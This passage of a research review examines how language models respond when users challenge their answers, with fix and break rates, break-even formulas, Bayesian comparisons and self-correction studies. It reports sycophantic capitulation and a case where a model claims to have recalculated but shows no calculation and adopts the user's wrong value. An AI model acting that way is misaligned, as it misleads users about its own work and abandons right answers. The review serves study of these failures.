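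Any model that is right less than half the time will score below zero if it gives the same confidence to every answer, so Llama's negative score does not by itself show the systematic overconfidence that Saadat and Nemzer infer from it. Llama was right 36.5% of the time. If it had given a confidence of 37 every time, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated but would have scored −1,998, worse than its actual score.

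### When a challenge is worth making

The broken and fixed counts can show when a user should challenge an answer. Reitich's rule, which compares the fix rate f with the break rate b across a set of answers, also works for a single answer if p is the chance that this answer is right. Solving the rule for p gives a break-even point:

challenge if p < f / (f + b)

The user challenges answers whose chance of being right is below the break-even point and leaves the others alone.

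| Model | "Are you sure?" fix rate | "Are you sure?" break rate | Break-even point | "You are wrong!" fix rate | "You are wrong!" break rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.6% | 1.2% | 95% | 35.5% | 8.3% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 6.9% | 68% | 15.9% | 71.0% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.4% | 8.2% | 53% | 14.2% | 19.2% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.0% | 54.1% | 14% | 16.4% | 22.6% | 42% |

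On these figures, asking Gemini "Are you sure?" helps if its answer has less than a 95% chance of being right. Asking GPT-5.2 helps only if that chance is below 14%, and a user with that much doubt would do better to look for another source.

"You are wrong!" corrected more errors than "Are you sure?" in all four models. In every model except GPT-5.2, it also changed more right answers to wrong ones, which lowered the break-even point. A forceful challenge can therefore correct more errors and still be a worse choice overall.

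Challenging also takes time and may cost money. If c is the smallest improvement in the chance of a right answer that would make the challenge worth the trouble, the rule becomes:

challenge if p < (f − c) / (f + b)

When c is 2 percentage points, the break-even points for "Are you sure?" fall to 87% for Gemini, 58% for Claude and 11% for GPT-5.2. If c is as large as the fix rate, the challenge is never worthwhile, because even an answer that is certainly wrong is too unlikely to be fixed.

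The rule assumes that the fix and break rates are the same at every level of confidence. This is unlikely, since a model may give up a right answer more easily when it was unsure of it. Suppose Claude has a 60% chance of being right on a group of questions, and asking "Are you sure?" breaks 20% of its right answers there instead of 6.9%. With the fix rate still at 14.5%, asking would lower accuracy by about 6 points, even though 60% is below Claude's overall break-even point of 68%.

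Saadat and Nemzer recorded a confidence level for each answer they challenged and released their data. The paper doesn't calculate fix and break rates separately for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, but readers could do so from the data.

The rule also needs a realistic value of p. A model's self-reported confidence is often too high, so a user who relied on it would challenge too few answers. Some of the counts are very small. If Gemini had switched from right to wrong on four answers instead of two, its break-even point would have been 91%. The rates come from difficult mathematics and reasoning questions, so they may not apply to a question about a child's medicine.

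The benchmark has no follow-up that asks for the answer again without expressing doubt. Some answers might have changed anyway, so the figures don't show how much of GPT-5.2's decline was caused by the words "Are you sure?" A researcher needs that comparison to tell whether doubt caused the changes, though a user deciding whether to ask the question cares mainly about what happens afterwards.

### What happens when the user suggests an answer

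People often challenge an answer by suggesting another, as when a parent writes "Isn't it 15 mL?" In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the challenge and the suggestion separately, using open models on short factual questions. In some conversations, the user said the answer was wrong without offering another. In others, the user supplied an answer, which was sometimes correct and sometimes a plausible mistake.

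Supplying an answer had a far larger effect on errors than telling the models they were wrong. When the user said only "I think that's wrong," the models abandoned right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. When the user supplied the correct answer, the models corrected many of their errors, whether or not the user also said they were wrong. They also gave up many right answers when the user supplied a plausible wrong one.

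Tran examined 81 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that were still wrong after the user had asked once more. Further requests, up to the fifth turn of the conversation, corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Giving the model the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on how the user phrased it. In two preregistered follow-ups covering four models, every approach that didn't supply the answer corrected fewer than 15% of such errors.

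This doesn't help the users who need to ask, because they don't know the answer. The models also often copied what the user wrote. On two of the datasets, 70% to 91% of the corrected answers from Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B repeated it word for word. If the parent suggests 15 mL and the model agrees, that is weak evidence that 15 mL is right, because the model might have agreed with 50 mL too.

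Outside evidence can have a similar effect. Tran gave the models a sentence retrieved by a search program for each question. When the sentence contained the correct answer, it fixed 67% to 76% of the persistent errors. Sentences without the correct answer fixed no more than 16% by any of Tran's scoring methods, and in the worst case they turned 70% of right answers into wrong ones. A user who pastes in a loosely related source may therefore cause the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

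Giving the model an option to abstain was more informative. In Tran's test, Qwen2.5-7B chose this option for 94% of the persistent errors and 62% of the answers that had stayed right. Abstaining was therefore a sign of error, but a user who rejected every answer on which the model abstained would also reject most of the right ones.

Tran also measured the model's confidence in several ways during these conversations, and the measures did not change together. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy stayed the same or improved, while the likelihood of its answer often rose in the same turns. The probability it gave to its answer being true barely changed in most conversations, but it fell by 0.85 on average when a plausible wrong suggestion made the model abandon a right answer. A drop in stated confidence after "Are you sure?" may therefore reflect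 the length of the conversation more than new doubt about the answer.

### How much the wording of the test matters

Comparisons between challenges can also mislead if only one of them supplies an answer. Gupta and colleagues examined the SycEval benchmark, which had reported that models give in more when the user objects before they answer than afterwards. In the two mildest versions of the objection, only the early form named an answer, so the named answer could explain the result instead of the timing.

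Gupta and colleagues added the missing comparison, a later objection that also named an answer. They tested three small open models in five combinations of model and question format. In all five, naming an answer raised the share of responses that matched it, by an average of 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five combinations, so models gave in less when the objection came first.

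The instruction about how to format the reply also affected how often models gave in. SycEval placed this instruction in the challenge. When Gupta and colleagues put a similar instruction in the original question instead, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B gave in 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. The wording also differed slightly, so position may not explain the whole change.

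Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each challenge, while the FlipFlop experiment used settings that make a model pick its most likely next word each time. Gupta and colleagues point out that if a model changes its answer 20% of the time, its most likely response is still to keep its answer, so a test that looks only at that response would miss the problem.

Stronger language doesn't have a consistent effect either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." It found that more aggressive challenges made models more likely to agree with the user. But in Saadat and Nemzer's test of GPT-5.2, the mild question did more damage than the flat contradiction. Averaging over many wordings, as the study with 11 challenges did, makes a result less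 dependent on any one phrase, but it can hide a model's particular weakness.

### Is it sycophancy?

The usual explanation for these changes is sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. Developers often train models on human judgements of which responses are better. Gupta and colleagues credit Sharma and colleagues (2023) with showing that human raters, and the systems trained to imitate their judgements, can prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. A model trained on such judgements may learn to give in when a user objects.

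Claude Sonnet 4.5's results fit this explanation well. It abandoned 71% of its right answers when the user said "You are wrong!" without giving a reason. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes another example that is hard to explain as honest reconsideration. After working through 54 rounds of arithmetic, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered a larger-or-smaller question. When the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite answer, the model wrote that it had recalculated, but it showed no calculation and gave a new wrong value that supported the user's answer. It kept its original answer when the user expressed no opinion.

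The model's reasoning can also stay correct while its answer changes. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under pressure for eight turns. In models that were strong at reasoning, the most common failure was switching to a wrong final answer while the written reasoning stayed correct throughout. The study calls this unfaithful capitulation, and distinguishes it from cases where the reasoning and the answer go wrong together. It looks more like deference than a loss of knowledge, because the model had just written out the case for the right answer. Users who can see the reasoning can spot the problem by checking whether it still supports the answer.

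Other results fit the sycophancy explanation less well. If GPT-5.2 were simply deferring to the user, it should have given in more to "You are wrong!" than to "Are you sure?", but it did not. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that models learn different conversational habits for different challenges, which could explain the result but is hard to test without access to the training data.

Ordinary uncertainty seems to be another cause, since models in the FlipFlop experiment changed wrong answers more often than right ones. Models may also change answers partly because they prefer a particular one. When they judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, most of the changes in eight of the ten models were from "consistent" to "inconsistent". Laban and colleagues suggest that the models were being cautious. However, a model that called most summaries consistent at first would also have more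 of those answers to change.

Laban and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't depend on human approval. Challenges may be rare in training data and appear mostly in conversations where the first answer was wrong. A model could then learn that being challenged means it made a mistake. To test this, they trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 artificial conversations. The right response to the challenge was to correct the answer in half of them and to confirm it in the other half.

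Training Mistral on one task increased the accuracy it lost when challenged from 9.5 points to at least 17.3. Training on three tasks with 40 different challenges, mixed with ordinary instructions, cut the loss to 3.8 points. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, the loss was still 12.9 points, down from 26.5.

This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because practice at confirming right answers could help regardless of what had caused the changes. The training also nearly eliminated apologies, which had appeared in about 61% of conversations. But the versions trained on only one task almost never apologised either, and they lost more accuracy than before, so a model that stops apologising hasn't necessarily become better at deciding when to change its answer.

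### Newer models and longer conversations

All four models in the Certainty Robustness Benchmark now have newer successors, so their break-even points shouldn't guide anyone using a current model. Better accuracy in the newer models doesn't show how they respond to a challenge. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on conversations where users had flagged factual errors. That test checks whether the model makes errors, including the ones users had flagged, but not whether it would correct an error or abandon a right answer when challenged.

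*FIGS* (2026) tests current models under social pressure, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It uses 390 conversations that could lead a model into sycophancy and 110 that test whether the model is cold towards a user who deserves support. With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models tested were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Seven of them were cold in at most 5.5% of the conversations that tested for it.

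Replies after the first accounted for 94% of the sycophancy failures that the study cites and 99% of the most severe ones. A test that stops at the first reply would miss nearly all of them, and even two-turn tests like FlipFlop may miss some that develop over a longer exchange. *FIGS* measures failures in the model's conduct rather than counting right answers lost and wrong answers fixed, so its results can't be used to calculate new break-even points.

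The researchers also tried a system prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy. It reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but seven showed significantly more of the opposite failure across the full set of conversations. The new failures were often serious, with 51% receiving a severity score of 3 or 4. Such a prompt can make a model less sycophantic without making it better at telling when the user is right.

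## Comparing a model's change of mind with Bayes' rule

Some loss of confidence after a challenge is reasonable. If a pharmacist says that 33 mL looks wrong, both the parent and the chatbot should become less sure of it. Counting fixed and broken answers doesn't show whether a model changed its confidence by the right amount. Bayes' rule gives that amount if the researcher knows how confident the model was and how reliable the challenger is. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to obtain both numbers.

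### The two-turn design

The study mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. For each question, Gemma chose a city's latitude from two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the right one, which kept Gemma's accuracy near 75%. Gemma replied with a letter and no explanation.

The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to each letter, after temperature scaling to bring it closer to the model's accuracy. On a separate set of 40,000 questions, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.88, so it separated right answers from wrong ones well.

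In the second turn, the prompt gave Gemma advice from a fictional language model, described as trained on the same dataset and between 50% and 100% accurate. The researchers chose whether this adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or gave neutral advice, with the adviser's answer replaced by "xx". The prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma then gave a final answer.

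A language model in this kind of test has only the text in its prompt, so researchers can record its first answer and confidence, then remove the answer before asking again. This lets them compare the same model's second answer with and without the first one in the prompt. Hiding the first answer would not work with people, because they remember what they have just said.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden and the advice was neutral, it had no new information and no earlier answer to stay consistent with, so any change had to come from random sampling or the slightly different prompt. The published averages imply that about 12% of its answers changed in this condition, while its average confidence stayed almost exactly where it should have been. The Certainty Robustness Benchmark lacks this control.

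In an ordinary chat, the first answer stays visible, so the neutral condition with the answer shown is the closer comparison. In that condition, Gemma never changed its answer, and GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its answers, compared with 35.2% when its first answer was hidden. Asking these models again in the same conversation would seldom produce a different answer, so random variation is a poor explanation for frequent changes after a challenge.

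### What an ideal observer would do

An ideal observer is a calculation of how far confidence should move on given advice. Suppose a model's confidence in option B is c, and an adviser with accuracy a chooses option A. The adviser would do this with probability 1 − a if B were right and with probability a if A were right. Bayes' rule then gives:

new confidence in B = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

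If the model is 80% sure of B and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, the probability of B under Bayes' rule is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The model's confidence should fall by about 17 percentage points, but it should keep B as its answer.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lost on average 2.58 times as much confidence as the ideal observer did. In this example, that would be a drop of about 43 points, to 37%, and the model would switch to A.

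This is an illustration, not a result from the experiment, because the ratio can't be the same in every case. An adviser with 100% accuracy should reduce the model's confidence to zero, so the model can't overshoot. With an adviser that is 50% accurate, the ideal change is zero and the ratio is undefined.

Gemma's response to agreement was much closer to the ideal. If the same adviser had chosen B, Gemma's confidence should have risen from 80% to about 90%. Its increases after agreement averaged 1.095 times the ideal ones, so it overreacted strongly only to disagreement.

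### When the model should switch

The formula also shows when an adviser should change the model's answer. Written as odds, it becomes:

new odds of B = c / (1 − c) × (1 − a) / a

The model should keep B if these odds are above 1, which happens exactly when c is greater than a. An ideal observer therefore switches only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy.

Kumaran and colleagues estimated the confidence at which Gemma switched answers half the time, using 10,000 questions per condition with the first answer hidden. The last column shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to an answer with that confidence.

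| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point | Ideal confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 77% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 88% |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 91% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, as the prompt stated. Gemma should have ignored the advice, but it changed its answer more than half the time when its confidence in that answer was below 0.77. When an adviser with 60% accuracy disagreed, Gemma was equally likely to keep or abandon an answer that still deserved 88% confidence.

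Kumaran and colleagues emphasise that Gemma's behaviour changed abruptly around these points, but an ideal observer that always chooses the more likely option would switch even more abruptly. Gemma's error was that its switching points were far too high. They did rise with the adviser's accuracy, and Gemma changed its mind less often when it had been more confident.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in nine models. The more competent a model was, the more reliable a source had to be to help it, so the same source could raise accuracy at one level of competence and lower it at another. But in five of the models, a source whose mistakes were near misses lowered accuracy over some range of competence, no matter how reliable the source was. An ideal observer would have no such range, because it would give a sufficiently reliable source the right weight.

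A model can follow Bayes' rule and still keep a wrong answer. Suppose the chatbot is 95% sure of 33 mL, the only alternative is 15 mL, and a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time says 15 mL. Under Bayes' rule, the chatbot should still be 68% sure of 33 mL. It would have updated correctly from a starting confidence that was much too high. A Bayesian test therefore checks whether a model responds sensibly to advice given its initial confidence, but it doesn't check whether that confidence was justified.

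### Seeing its own answer

Gemma changed its first answer less often when it could see that answer. Averaged over all kinds of advice, it changed 13.1% of its answers when they were shown and 32.5% when they were hidden. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 39.2% of the shown answers and 85.0% of the hidden ones.

When Gemma saw its first answer and received no advice, its confidence was 21 percentage points above the ideal. Seeing its answer shouldn't have raised its confidence, because it had produced that answer from the same question and the same knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues call this overconfidence a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to favour an option because they have already chosen it.

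The over- and underconfidence score is the average gap between a model's final confidence in its first choice and the ideal observer's:

score = average of (observed confidence − ideal confidence)

The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its scores follow this version. A positive score means the model was too confident in its first choice, and a negative score means it was not confident enough.

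| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Neutral | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

An almost perfect score, close to zero, can result from two errors that cancel out. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.007 when it could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, because seeing the answer made it too confident and the disagreement made it lose too much confidence. For the 12B model, the researchers subtracted the effect of seeing the answer and found that disagreement moved its confidence twice as far as it should have.

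The balance was different in GPT-4o. Its answer was also visible in the last row, but its confidence was 25 points too low. When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o changed 83.8% of the answers it could see, nearly as many as the 87.9% it changed when they were hidden.

GPT-4o's results also show why the neutral control matters. Asking the model again with the answer hidden, and without any opposing advice, left its confidence 15 points below the ideal. Opposing advice widened the gap to 31.2 points, so about half of the underconfidence was there without it. The researchers report that GPT-4o overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.44, but they did not subtract the underconfidence already present in the neutral control, so the figure probably overstates the effect of the advice. Gemma 3 12B's figure of 2.58 doesn't have this problem, because its confidence in the neutral control was almost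 ideal.

### Why the model keeps its answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the choice-supportive bias could be explained by the model copying the visible answer without reconsidering the question. They asked Gemma to choose the even number from a pair, a task it always got right, and in one condition replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, averaged over all kinds of advice, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time.

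Gemma must therefore have used the question as well as the first answer. However, this task was so easy that a planted mistake would have been obvious, so the result doesn't rule out some copying on harder questions, where mistakes are harder to detect.

Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the text. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the first answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). This bias was about as large as in the original experiment according to the main text, but significantly smaller according to a figure caption.

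The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. Gemma changed 33.2% of these answers when it could see them and 31.3% when it couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model was favouring its own answer, not just any answer it had seen.

This is good evidence that ownership matters, but the changed prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which might have made Gemma more likely to reject the answer. A stricter test would describe Gemma's own accuracy the same way, or leave that description out of both prompts.

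The result also distinguishes this bias from implicit answer conditioning, in which reasoning text makes an answer more predictable. The first answer was in the prompt whoever had supposedly written it, so its presence alone does not explain the bias. A user could therefore ask the model to assess an answer as someone else's work. The experiment shows that this can make a model more likely to change an answer, but not that the changes are more often right.

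*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) also found a choice-supportive bias. Its size depended heavily on the prompt design and the amount of context kept, and it increased with the models' perceived control. The bias may be weaker in larger models.

### Other models and questions

Opposing advice had an even larger effect on Gemma 3 27B than on the 12B model. Its loss of confidence averaged 3.40 times the ideal, and its response to agreeing advice 1.26 times. This asymmetry appeared in all three models whose confidence the researchers could compare with the ideal observer's.

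OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so its confidence could not be measured. But it showed the same tendency to keep its first answer. It changed 18.1% of its answers when it could see the first one and 42.6% when it couldn't.

A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model did not fit the pattern. It performed near chance on latitudes, so the researchers instead asked it which of two numbers was divisible by 8. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), and the adviser's stated accuracy made no significant difference. A Bayesian comparison would mean little for a model that can't use the advice.

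Kumaran and colleagues then tested Gemma 3 12B on factual questions with four options. They fitted a statistical model that predicted Gemma's final confidence and changes of mind from its initial confidence, the advice, and whether it could see its initial answer. The best version gave opposing and supporting advice separate weights. That version also closely fitted Gemma's responses to school mathematics questions, so the two biases are not limited to questions about city latitudes. The researchers did not repeat the ideal-observer comparison on these questions.

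### Whether the model should believe the adviser

The ideal observer assumes that the adviser's stated accuracy is true, but the researchers had made it up. The opposing adviser always chose the option Gemma hadn't chosen, so it was right only when Gemma was wrong, which was about a quarter of the time, even when the prompt called it 90% accurate. Gemma could not discover this from a single question, though a model might still reasonably distrust such a claim.

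Distrust of the adviser's accuracy doesn't explain why Gemma lost more confidence than the ideal observer, because distrust should have made it lose less. Distrust might, however, help explain why Gemma often kept an answer that was visible to it.

A model could also have a reason to move further. In ordinary conversation, people rarely mention a disagreement at random, so the model might take the second prompt as a hint that its first answer was wrong. Laban and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn from training data to associate challenges with mistakes. The ideal observer uses only the adviser's answer and accuracy, so a comparison with it would count any reaction to such a hint as an error.

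The formula also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. If both were trained on the same data, as described in the prompt, they would probably share some mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than the formula assumes. Gemma's response to agreement may therefore have been less appropriate than its ratio of 1.095 suggests.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential. They doubt that sycophancy is the full explanation, because they would expect it to exaggerate the effects of both agreement and disagreement. The advice in their experiments always came from another language model, not from the user. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models don't treat algorithmic and human advisers consistently, so the results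 may not carry over to advice from a person.

The experiment's biggest limit for judging explanations is that Gemma and the adviser each chose a letter without giving reasons. Explaining an answer might make the model less likely to change it, or might reveal a mistake that makes the model more likely to change it. The models are also old, and newer ones may switch answers at different points.

### Bayesian tests without a stated accuracy

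In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask a model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely that evidence would be otherwise. Bayes' rule turns these three estimates into the confidence the model should have after seeing the evidence, which the researchers compare with the confidence it states. Because the model supplies all three estimates, the test doesn't need an adviser with a known accuracy.

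Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a negotiation will end in a deal. It also estimates that a friendly message would be 60% likely if a deal were coming and 20% likely if not. After a friendly message arrives, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a deal at (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 67%. If the model's new estimate is 90%, it has increased its estimate more than its earlier probabilities justify, whether or not the negotiation ends in a deal.

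The six models in the main comparison did poorly on this test even when the prompt included nobody's opinion. Their root-mean-square error ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and what different cultures would accept.

Atwell and colleagues then added an opinion, which they attributed either to a named third person or to the user. All six models moved further towards the opinion when it was the user's. The extra movement was equivalent to going from 50% to about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 50% to 76% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. This comparison is good evidence of sycophancy because only the opinion's source changed.

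Their claim about how sycophancy affects Bayesian error is weaker. They report that error increased when a model had already moved too far and the user's opinion pushed it further in the same direction. But they selected exactly those cases, so the increase was guaranteed. They also calculate the ideal confidence without the user's opinion, so even a reasonable response to a well-informed user can count as an error.

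### From advice to arguments

Arguments are harder to test than advice because nobody can state in advance how strong they are. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gave models arguments for the prosecution and the defence, then compared the models' conviction rates with Bayesian predictions. Larger models followed the predictions moderately well, but all the models deviated from them systematically, even when told to follow Bayes' rule.

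*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people rather than with Bayes' rule, and found significant differences in how the two responded to the same arguments. This comparison can't show which responded correctly, because people don't reliably follow Bayes' rule either.

A model's own reasoning can be tested too, even when nobody knows the right answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the principle that a Bayesian reasoner can't predict the direction in which it will change its mind. If it expected to become more confident after thinking, it should already be more confident. Across many questions, its initial belief should therefore say nothing about the direction of the change:

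change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

For an ideal reasoner, M is zero. If M is 0.10, two beliefs that start at 30% and 80% will move 5 percentage points further apart on average. He et al. call this pattern "belief entrenchment", because reasoning tends to push a model further towards the side it already favoured.

They tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly changed the overall average.

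A positive M can also come from good reasoning, which will tend to make a model's beliefs more extreme if they were too cautious at first. But on the forecasting questions, a larger M (ignoring its sign) went with less accurate forecasts, so excessive initial caution is unlikely to explain the whole result. He and colleagues did not find the same relation for paper decisions.

These results fit the choice-supportive bias. In both cases, a model's own text seems to strengthen the view it already holds. The overreaction to disagreement occurs when the opposing view comes from outside, and a model reasoning alone doesn't encounter outside views.

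### Confidence during a debate

A debate exposes a model to the opposing view and allows another check on its confidence. Only one side can win, so if two debaters judge their chances sensibly from the same arguments, their estimates should add up to about 100%. If both claim a 75% chance, at least one is overconfident, and a researcher can tell this without knowing who argued better. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) applied this test to 60 debates among ten models, which privately rated their chances after each round.

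In *CRAwDAD* (2025), pairs of models debated questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answers did not become less confident after criticism, and those that gave in often became more confident in their opponent's answer than they had been in their own. The prompt had told the models to be confident, which may have affected both results. Still, debate corrected 577 wrong answers that models had given with confidence above 90%, so criticism was often useful even when a model was highly confident.

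The confidence a model states to users may barely change when the model is challenged. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models that answer questions about images and asked for their confidence before and after. Repeating the same assertion three times could make a model abandon a right answer, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 under any type of challenge. Kumaran and colleagues found much larger shifts in the probabilities behind the answers, though with different models and questions. A user who sees only "95% confident" before and after the answer changes can't tell that the second answer deserves less trust.

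## Whether a model can check its own explanation

A model can review its explanation before a user challenges it. The chatbot in the syrup example might notice that 44 is a weight in pounds and correct the dose before the parent reads it. Researchers test this ability by asking a model to verify its own answer, by planting an error in its reasoning, or by showing it the same flawed text labeled in one case as its own work and in another as someone else's.

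### Self-correction in 2023

By 2023, several papers had reported large gains from asking models to correct themselves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on an answer key. The earlier researchers had used the key to stop the model as soon as its answer was right, so it could fix its mistakes but had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

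Huang and colleagues also tested the models without the answer key. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again with the feedback in view. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds.

| Model and questions | First answer | With answer key | Without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
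| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Even the 14-point gain on common-sense questions is weak evidence of self-correction. Each question has five options, so a program that kept GPT-3.5's correct answers and made up to two guesses among the untried options for each wrong one would have reached about 88% accuracy.

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in all four cases. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They add that the review prompt may have pushed models towards another option, since the wrong options in the common-sense questions often look relevant. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on those questions fell less, by at most three points after two rounds, whichever of three review prompts was used.

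Self-correction can fail even when the prompt is unbiased and the model always picks its most likely next word, the conditions under which *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that it works. Huang and colleagues had met both conditions when they told Llama 2 that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and its accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 64.0% to 36.5%.

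### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

A change in accuracy doesn't show whether a model is bad at finding its errors or too ready to abandon right answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured these two problems separately. Their "Confidence Level" is the share of right answers that stay right (100% minus the break rate), and their "Critique Score" is the share of wrong answers that become right (the fix rate).

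Most of the 11 models tested kept their right answers and fixed few wrong ones. On school mathematics, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model kept 99.1% of its right answers and fixed 3.7% of its errors. GPT-4 Turbo changed far more of its answers on academic questions. It fixed 49.6% of its errors but kept only 88.4% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3%.

The researchers then gave Llama3-8B three different review prompts. One asked the question again, one encouraged confidence in the first answer, and one told the model to look for errors. The first two columns below are averages over three datasets. The accuracy changes for the second and third prompts are calculated from the published rates, with one misprint corrected.

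| Review prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | School mathematics | Academic subjects | Yes/no reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 90.9% | 29.3% | +7.1 points | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Encourage confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% | +4.9 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Look for errors | 67.8% | 48.7% | −1.9 | −4.4 | −4.8 |

Of the three prompts, the one that told the model to be critical fixed the most errors, but it was also the only one that lowered accuracy, because it led the model to change right answers as well as wrong ones. A developer who counted only the corrections would have chosen the worst prompt.

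Training did better than prompting. Yang and colleagues gave models questions, each with a right or wrong first answer, and trained them to give the correct final answer. These models kept a larger share of the right answers and fixed a larger share of the wrong ones than models given ordinary training on correct answers.

### Asking a model to verify its answer

A check can be useful even if the model never revises anything, because an operator can withhold answers that fail the check. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this with five small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains ones that invite common misconceptions.

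In this test, Phalod calculates how likely the model would be to write each option, without having it write an answer. The two forms of answer-token likelihood used are LL-SUM, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of the option's tokens, and LL-AVG, which is equivalent to taking their geometric mean.

Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 40%, and another is two tokens with a probability of 50% each. LL-SUM ranks the first option higher, because 40% is more than 50% × 50% = 25%. LL-AVG ranks the second higher, because it uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 50% for the second option and 40% for the first. Phalod turns the scores into confidences by rescaling them to add up to 100% across the options. With only these two options, LL-SUM would give 40 / (40 + 25), or 62%, to the first, and LL-AVG would give 50 / (50 + 40), or 56%,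 to the second.

Phalod shows the same model the question and the answer LL-AVG chose, and asks whether that answer is true or false. The probabilities of "true" and "false" give a verification confidence, in the same way as the probability of "yes". The table gives the AUROC of each score, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: verification | ARC: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: verification | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
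|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
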